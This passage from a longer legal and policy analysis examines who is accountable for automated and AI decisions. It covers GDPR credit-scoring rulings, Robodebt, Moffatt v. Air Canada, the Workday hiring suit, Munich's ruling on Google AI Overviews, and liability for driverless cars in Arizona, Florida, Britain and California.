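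The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to ask a bank that did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation. Like the bank, Loi and Spielkamp's personnel officer could answer truthfully but could not give the reason that mattered.

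It is less clear how much reliance counts as strong. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, its officers are adding very little. If it refuses 55 after reading their files, the score is probably one factor among several. The Court set no threshold, and lenders control most of the data that would show where they stand. But the test at least looks at what happens to applicants rather than at whether a person's name appears on the form. (How well human reviewers catch errors is a matter for the section on the Minab strike.)

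Under these rules, a scheme like Robodebt in an EU country would probably have needed a law that authorised automated debt decisions and protected the people affected. If Australia had had the same rules, its government would have had to ask parliament for such a law, and the income averaging would have been hard to hide during the debate.

### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet then refused to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrets.

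The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far the outcome would have changed with different personal data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

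One sentence would have been enough to explain the decision to the woman with the false debt: "We assumed that you earned A$650 in every fortnight of the year." She would have seen the mistake at once. If a model had combined hundreds of facts to reach the decision, the explanation would have to leave most of them out, and she would have to trust whoever chose what to include.

An explanation can also be accurate even if the rule it describes is bad. She would have learned from the sentence about A$650 what Centrelink did, but not whether the law allowed it. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, goes further and imagines an agency whose decision is clear, consistent and formally correct, but where nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule is the way it is. Yao argues that people still need usable reasons, a way to challenge the decision and a remedy,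 even when the system does its task perfectly.

Explanations may even shift responsibility to the wrong person. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) warns that explanations can give people a false impression of control over a system, which its designers can then use to blame them for the result. If a Robodebt letter had said "you did not provide payslips", this would have been true of many recipients, but it would have made the government's lack of evidence look like the recipients' carelessness.

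Each of Carney's rulings settled a single case, and the European rights also belong to individuals, most of whom never use them. For review to correct a whole system, somebody has to publish the results, notice when the same fault recurs and have the power to suspend the method. The Royal Commission recommended new legislation on automated government decisions, with plain-language explanations and a clear route to review, and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek confirmed in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger rules.

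### What makes people accept a decision

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision affect people's views of automated decisions. They showed 267 people scenarios about loan applications that varied all three. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, though a study this size could easily miss a small one.

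People seem to care more about human involvement when the question is political. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge EU decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and results about equally whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

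These ratings do not show that a decision deserves acceptance, partly because people judge procedures by what they get out of them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) asked online workers about an algorithm that would decide whether they received a valuable qualification. Workers rated the algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was heavily biased against some groups.

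Bad reasons can persuade people too. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, researchers asked 120 people at a photocopier to let them go first. The researchers either gave no reason, said they were in a rush, or gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
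| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For the small favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the real one. For the larger favour, the empty reason made no difference, while the real one raised agreement by 18 points. The groups were small, and favours at a photocopier are very different from benefits decisions, but the result suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when a request demands more of them. It also suggests that an agency could get people to accept minor decisions by sending explanations that contain no real reasons.

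Repayments are an even worse guide to legitimacy than survey ratings. The Australian government recovered money from about 88% of the people it pursued under Robodebt. Some paid because they believed the letter, and others because they could not find their payslips. Some had no choice, because the government took the money from their tax refunds.

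## Chatbots, hiring software and search summaries in court

The people harmed by Robodebt knew which government to sue, but when a company's AI system gives a customer bad advice, rejects a job application or invents an accusation, the two sides may first have to argue about whose act it was. Courts have attributed such output to companies by treating it as the company's own careless statement, by treating one company as the agent of another, or by treating a company as the publisher of what its software writes.

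### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

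Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the "separate legal entity" phrase as the airline's own, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

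Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on an untrue or misleading statement. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site less reliable than another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers could not consider how well the airline had tested it. In effect he inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and the airline's poor excuses. If courts did this routinely, negligence would come close to strict liability. In an email to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem rather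 superficial. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from older rules about pre-programmed tools.

The result in Moffatt's case was the opposite of the one in *Pintarich*, where a computer-generated letter did not bind the Australian tax office because it did not record a decision. Moffatt did not need to prove that anyone at Air Canada had decided anything, because the claim was about information given carelessly.

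### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Many employers use Workday's software to receive and screen applications. Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

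American laws against hiring discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so the term here refers to Workday, not its software.

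Claimants normally use agency to hold a principal vicariously liable for its agent's acts, but Mobley is using it to hold the agent, Workday, liable. He can do so because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. If employers let Workday reject some applicants and recommend others, they have delegated part of an employer's traditional work to it. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, because an employer who uses one to filter applicants still makes all the judgements.

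Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but Mobley can still argue that the software had a disparate impact, meaning that it screened out a protected group at a higher rate without adequate justification. Suppose it passes 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants. The second rate is 60% of the first, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. An employer with 20 Black applicants would see about four pass instead of six, which could easily be chance. Chance is a very unlikely explanation when a supplier screens 20,000 Black applicants and 3,600 pass instead of 6,000.

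The supplier may therefore be the only company that could notice the problem, which is a good reason to let applicants sue it. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice similarly put the duty to explain a credit score on the company that calculated it. However, figures pooled across employers can mislead if each employer has set its own criteria.

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday later argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to the case. *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* (Law360) reports that the judge called this "odd" for a company based in California, since it would apparently expose Workday to the laws of every other state instead. In the latest reported step, in June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves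 forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims under California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The rulings establish only that a supplier can be liable if Mobley's allegations are true.

### Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results (LG München I, case number 26 O 869/26).

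When someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Users who accepted the suggestion saw an overview that began with "yes", described how the supposed scam worked and gave advice on what to do about it. The software had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

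The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

Google relied on earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court that search engines were liable for other people's pages only after someone alerted them to an obvious violation. The court had reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines, and that search engines cannot check every page they list. Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

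The Munich judges thought the overview was different because it was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and with accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have checked it against those pages without contacting anyone, and people don't need overviews to use the internet. The judges compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, which can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside is accurate. They added that overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check all the links. But this overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so the effect of a prominent one is still uncertain.

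The court's best argument for holding Google responsible was that some victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones could not sue it either. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by attributing the words to Google, without having to find anyone at the company who was to blame.

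They could do so because a German court can order someone to stop an interference regardless of fault. The publishers received this order but no damages, which would normally require proof of fault. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The judges gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm's output is not a conviction that anybody has reached, so there was nobody who believed the accusation and could try to justify it.

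Google told Reuters on 12 June that it would appeal the German ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported.

On 1 June a Berlin court had declined to treat other AI Overviews as Google's own commercial communication. A perfume company had objected that the overviews recommended cheap imitations of its brands. The court found that Google was not using the trademarks to sell anything of its own, and that each statement linked to a matching search result. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a marked difference between the two courts' approaches and calls Berlin's more realistic. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) treats the rulings as compatible. This view is more convincing, because the trademark case involved a narrower legal question and the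 Berlin summaries stayed close to their sources.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an overview accurately summarises a false accusation on someone else's website. The Munich judges leaned towards holding Google responsible for that too. The complaints may have come from anonymous customer reviews, but the judges treated them as Google's own statements once its software had reworded them.

In American law the main provision is Section 230, passed in 1996, which says an internet company is not the publisher of information that somebody else provides. Schneier distinguishes two traditional roles, that of a phone company, which is not liable for what callers say, and that of a newspaper, which chooses its words and is liable for them. He thinks AI Overviews clearly belong with the newspaper. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*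 (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. American defamation law also requires fault, and a public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. This is difficult to prove when no employee has read the statement, but easier if the company has ignored a complaint.

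Schneier warns that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on five trillion searches a year and errors in about 10% of overviews. His figure assumes that every search produces an overview, so the real number is lower, and most mistakes do not defame anyone. Google argued in Munich that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the judges noted that it had not backed this up.

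### Who could have sued over MyCity?

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised people on starting and running a business, gave users dangerous information about the law. Farrar reports that, besides its advice about tips, it told them they could serve cheese nibbled by a rat and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. No official had written these answers. Under the Harvard team's scheme, the chatbot is a Pomeranian, so its owner should pay for the harm it does.

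Finding someone who could have made the city pay is harder than this suggests. Suppose a café owner asks the chatbot about tips, follows its answer for a year, and then has to give her staff $8,000 plus $3,000 in penalties. She relied on a chatbot, as Moffatt did, but the $8,000 already belonged to her staff. Her loss is at most the penalties and her legal costs. New York courts also make it difficult to sue a city for negligence in its governmental work. She would normally have to show that the city owed her a special duty beyond its duty to the public, and she generally could not use the chatbot's mistake to stop the city from enforcing the law.

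Her staff can recover their tips from the café. The chatbot's advice would not defeat their claim, though it might help the owner show that she acted in good faith. If the café has gone bankrupt, they have little hope of recovering anything from the city, because they never received or relied on its advice. The same goes for the employee who loses her job after reporting harassment. Nobody appears to have sued the city over the chatbot's advice. New Yorkers can hold officials to account through the city council and elections, but neither would get the waiters their tips back.

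### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Rivers thought Air Canada was making this kind of argument. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026), an article on an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, summarises the law.

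Under AB 316, the claimant still needs a ground for liability, such as negligence, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. For example, if Moffatt had read the linked page before buying the tickets, the chatbot's mistake would not have caused the loss.

Arguments about foreseeability could undo much of what the statute achieves. A developer may not argue that its system acted by itself, but it can make the nearly identical argument that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the system did. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how specific the foresight must be, which philosophers writing about blame also dispute. Air Canada could hardly have predicted the sentence about 90 days, but any airline can foresee that a chatbot will sometimes misstate its refund policy. If courts require only this general foresight,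 the argument will usually fail in cases of wrong advice. It will be stronger for acts that no company asked for, such as those of OpenAI's models at Hugging Face.

### Two companies and a contract

Holding the company responsible worked well for Moffatt, who dealt with one airline on its own website and had a screenshot and a known loss. Moffatt did not need to know whether Air Canada had bought the chatbot from a supplier.

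Suppose an employer tells a supplier's software to favour people with steady careers, and the supplier's model applies this by rejecting anyone with an employment gap of more than six months, including a woman who spent a year having cancer treatment. The employer can truthfully say that it never asked for a six-month rule, and the supplier can truthfully say that it was following the employer's instructions. AB 316 would not stop either from blaming the other, and the evidence is on their computers. She may not know which supplier's software rejected her. Suing both would help her, but she needs a legal ground against each. Mobley's agency theory could provide one against the supplier.

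The contract between the two companies may then determine who bears the loss. If the employer owes rejected applicants $2 million and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $100,000, the employer bears $1.9 million. Of the two, only the supplier can correct the model, but the contract gives it little financial reason to spend more than $100,000 doing so. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. If applicants can sue the supplier directly, as Mobley hopes to, the limit does not apply to their claims, though the supplier may have negotiated a right to recover the money from the employer.

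Companies can also try to shift the loss to the customer. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the standard terms for its flights, but Rivers rejected this defence because the airline had not given him a copy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a reply to Hedley's email, Low (2024) asked what the terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer. An airline might do better than Air Canada if it produces terms that exclude liability for its chatbot's answers, unless consumer law makes the exclusion invalid. Google could not have used this defence against the Munich publishers, because they were complaining about what it told other people.

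Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. This rule works for an airline's chatbot, but it could work badly for the personal AI agents that Visa and OpenAI plan to build to make purchases for users. If the user counts as the deployer, she is responsible for a purchase she did not want, made by software she cannot inspect. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility then, but his rule does not settle the question.

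In March 2026, an American court made Perplexity answer for what users had asked its shopping agent to do. The court temporarily barred the agent from logging into Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed, even though the account holders had. Perplexity's appeal was pending in June.

It was at least clear whose agent had logged in. Jordi Weinstock, one of the Harvard team, describes an AI agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, which makes it hard to reconstruct who or what made each decision. If several companies supplied the subagents, a customer might know that one of the companies had caused her loss but be unable to prove which. Under ordinary negligence rules she could then lose her case against every one of them, and reform of liability rules would have to address this.

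## Driverless cars and the person behind the wheel

No employee was checking the Air Canada chatbot's answers, so the dispute was about the company's responsibility. Many automated cars, however, have someone in the driver's seat who is supposed to take over when the software fails. How much control that person had in a crash depends on how the car worked and what the company had told her, but she is easy to blame because she was there and had a brake pedal. Arizona prosecutors, a Florida jury and the British Parliament have each divided responsibility between driver and company differently.

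### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

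The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left enough time to stop. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and finally settled on "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

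The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held off braking for one second without alerting Vasquez, because Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By then it was too late to avoid a collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

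The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that controlled the test, but its data showed no activity, and her phone's records showed it streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped before hitting Herzberg by braking fully about two seconds before the impact. The software had not yet registered an emergency at that point, so a driver who waited for the car's warning would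 have braked too late.

Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Managers could check videos of the operators but rarely did, even though such checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones in less than a year. The testing division had no dedicated safety manager. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People who watch a machine work correctly for that long tend to stop paying attention, which engineers call automation complacency. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

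### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

The NTSB does not assign blame, which left that to prosecutors. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a short letter, Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and sent the case back to Maricopa.

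A Maricopa grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Vasquez's lawyers said Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash.

Polk did not explain the decision, so the reasons for it can only be inferred. Vasquez broke a simple rule, and a camera recorded it. Uber's failings were many decisions about software, staffing and supervision, probably made by different people, and none of them looks much like a crime by itself. This is the problem of many hands, and Vasquez was the only one of those people in the car. Arizona also had no safety approval process for such tests, so Uber had no approval conditions to break.

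In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, denied that she had been watching the show and argued that she was doing what Uber had told her to do. Their better argument was that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of with someone monitoring an automated one. The comparison mattered because negligent homicide required a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done. If most people's attention drifts while monitoring an automated car, some inattention is not a gross departure, though streaming a television show may still be one.

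### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the Uber crash to illustrate a pattern in accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's other examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors on other aircraft. Elish argues that designers and regulators create this situation by using automation for routine flying and relying on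 people in emergencies. People are bad at taking over at the last moment, and they get worse as automation gives them less practice.

Not every accident has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated to technicians that it had delivered no radiation. The fault became public slowly, after months of inquiry, and newspapers blamed the computer. According to Elish, operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, and when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

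Vasquez fits the first half of Elish's definition better than the second. She absorbed the blame, but she also had a clear view, a working brake and a rule against using her phone, so she meets the usual conditions for deserving some of it. She could not control the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes or the empty seat beside her. Uber chose all three, and her guilt does not make it any less responsible for them. As the lawyer and engineer Bryant Walker Smith told Streetsblog USA (2020), the charge against her "does not vindicate Uber in any way". Visual Expert, a website on human error in accidents, goes further and argues that the NTSB's finding about Vasquez contradicts the agency's own analysis of how poorly people supervise automation.

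Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In Tempe, the two fell on different parties, since the company paid the family while the employee received a criminal record.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

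Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jurors valued the losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

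| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | about $243 million |

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, unlike states with joint and several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's 67%. McGee had already settled. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

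McGee and Vasquez were both plainly careless. Unlike the court in Vasquez's case, the Miami jury could examine the driver and the company together, and it concluded that Tesla's design and marketing of Autopilot had helped make McGee inattentive. A company that can foresee that drivers will stop watching has to design for their inattention.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the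 court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if it is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, or $387 million if it is based on the full $129 million, in which case the punitive award could stand. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

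The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides most of the responsibility before a car is on the road, whereas a jury divides it years after a crash.

A company that wants the government to authorise a car as self-driving must become its "authorised self-driving entity". The company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the government for whether the car keeps driving safely and legally. If the car doesn't, the company faces fines, orders to fix the problem and the loss of its authorisation, but it does not stand trial for careless driving. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau is therefore a little loose in describing the entity as primarily responsible for driving offences while the car drives itself. Withholding safety information from the government, however, is a crime.

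The person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she need not watch the road, and she has immunity from prosecution for the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She must still be fit to drive and have insurance. Section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires her to prove that she qualifies for the immunity if she relies on it in a criminal case. Most of the evidence will be data that the car recorded, so she may depend on the company for her defence.

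When a car is about to reach its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a signal that the person behind the wheel must take over within a set period. The period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely throughout it. Her immunity ends when the period does, whether or not she has taken over. If she does not respond, the car must still be able to cope safely, for example by slowing to a stop.

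Some cars, such as robotaxis, have nobody in charge, so a licensed operator has to oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The passengers have no driving duties.

A separate 2018 statute, which the new Act adapts, governs compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective, though the insurer may have to.

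Little of this is in force yet. Most of the Act starts only when ministers set a date, according to the official notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services started on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). From 7 January 2027, certain marketing terms will be reserved for authorised vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The government aims to put the whole Act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. No start date for the user-in-charge's immunity appears to have been reported.

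### Ten seconds after a handover request

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway while the woman in the driver's seat answers an email. The car detects roadworks ahead and signals her to take over. She looks up but does not touch the wheel. Ten seconds after the signal, the car hits a road worker, whose losses come to $3 million.

If prosecutors took the same approach as Arizona's, they would look at her conduct first, and she would be in a worse position than Vasquez, who had 0.2 seconds' warning. She had a duty to watch the road throughout, so she breached it as soon as she opened the email. She might be convicted without anyone in court asking why the car drove into roadworks it had detected. The worker's $3 million would depend on a separate lawsuit or settlement.

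A Florida jury would hear about both her email and the car. It might ask whether ten seconds was enough, and whether the company's advertising had led her to think she could work on the motorway. Nobody could know before the verdict how the jury would divide the fault. If it did so as the Miami jury did, the company would owe $990,000 and she would owe $2.01 million. If she had $100,000 of insurance and no savings, the worker would collect $1.09 million of the $3 million.

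In Britain, with the Act fully in force, the result would depend on the length of the transition period. If it was 15 seconds, she would still have her immunity, and the company would have to explain the crash to the government. If it was eight seconds, her immunity would have ended two seconds before the impact, and prosecutors could charge her with careless driving even though she never started to drive. The company might also have to answer for the crash, because the car should have coped safely when she didn't respond. In either case, the insurer would pay the worker the full $3 million, since ordinary compulsory motor insurance would cover her liability if she counted as the driver.

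The British arrangement is clearly the best of the three for the worker. For the woman in the driver's seat it is mostly better, because she knows beforehand when she has to pay attention. The weak point is the end of the transition period, when someone who was lawfully reading her email a few seconds earlier becomes answerable for a car in trouble. That could turn into a new moral crumple zone if the government approves periods that suit alert test drivers but not ordinary people. (The section on the Minab strike looks at a related problem, how well people check what a machine recommends.)

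### Cars with nobody at the wheel in California

Robotaxis already operate in California without a driver whom police could fine. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, police can issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when its car breaks a traffic rule. The DMV can also restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules include licensing and training standards for staff who assist the cars remotely. Those standards are sensible, but a remote assistant who handles many cars could become a convenient person to blame.

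On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, from driverless operation on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another seemed to try to get around a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers commercial rides and driverless tests, and will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

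This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. The DMV could demand an explanation, judge it inadequate and impose a consequence without waiting for a death or finding a guilty employee. Arizona had no comparable forum when Uber was testing there. The arrangement relies on companies giving the DMV accurate information. Waymo's rival Cruise lost its permits for driverless cars in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian and the DMV accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

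### What a better safety record changes

CBS News reports that Waymo defends its cars with its own safety data. If those cars are in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, they would have 18 such crashes for every 100 the human drivers had.

Avoiding those 82 crashes would be a strong reason to let the cars drive, but it would not explain to someone hurt in one of the other 18 why the car hit her. A surgeon with the best survival rate in the country still has to explain why he left a sponge in a patient. A specific fault may also not show up in the average, which covers all of a company's driving. Freeway construction zones are a tiny part of that driving, so the cars could be dangerous there even if they were excellent everywhere else.

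Shared software makes this worse. If a tired driver wanders into roadworks, we learn little about how the next driver will behave. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure, after similar incidents six months earlier, and any of the company's other cars might have done the same. It is reasonable to hold a company to account for a repeated error of this kind before anyone gets hurt.

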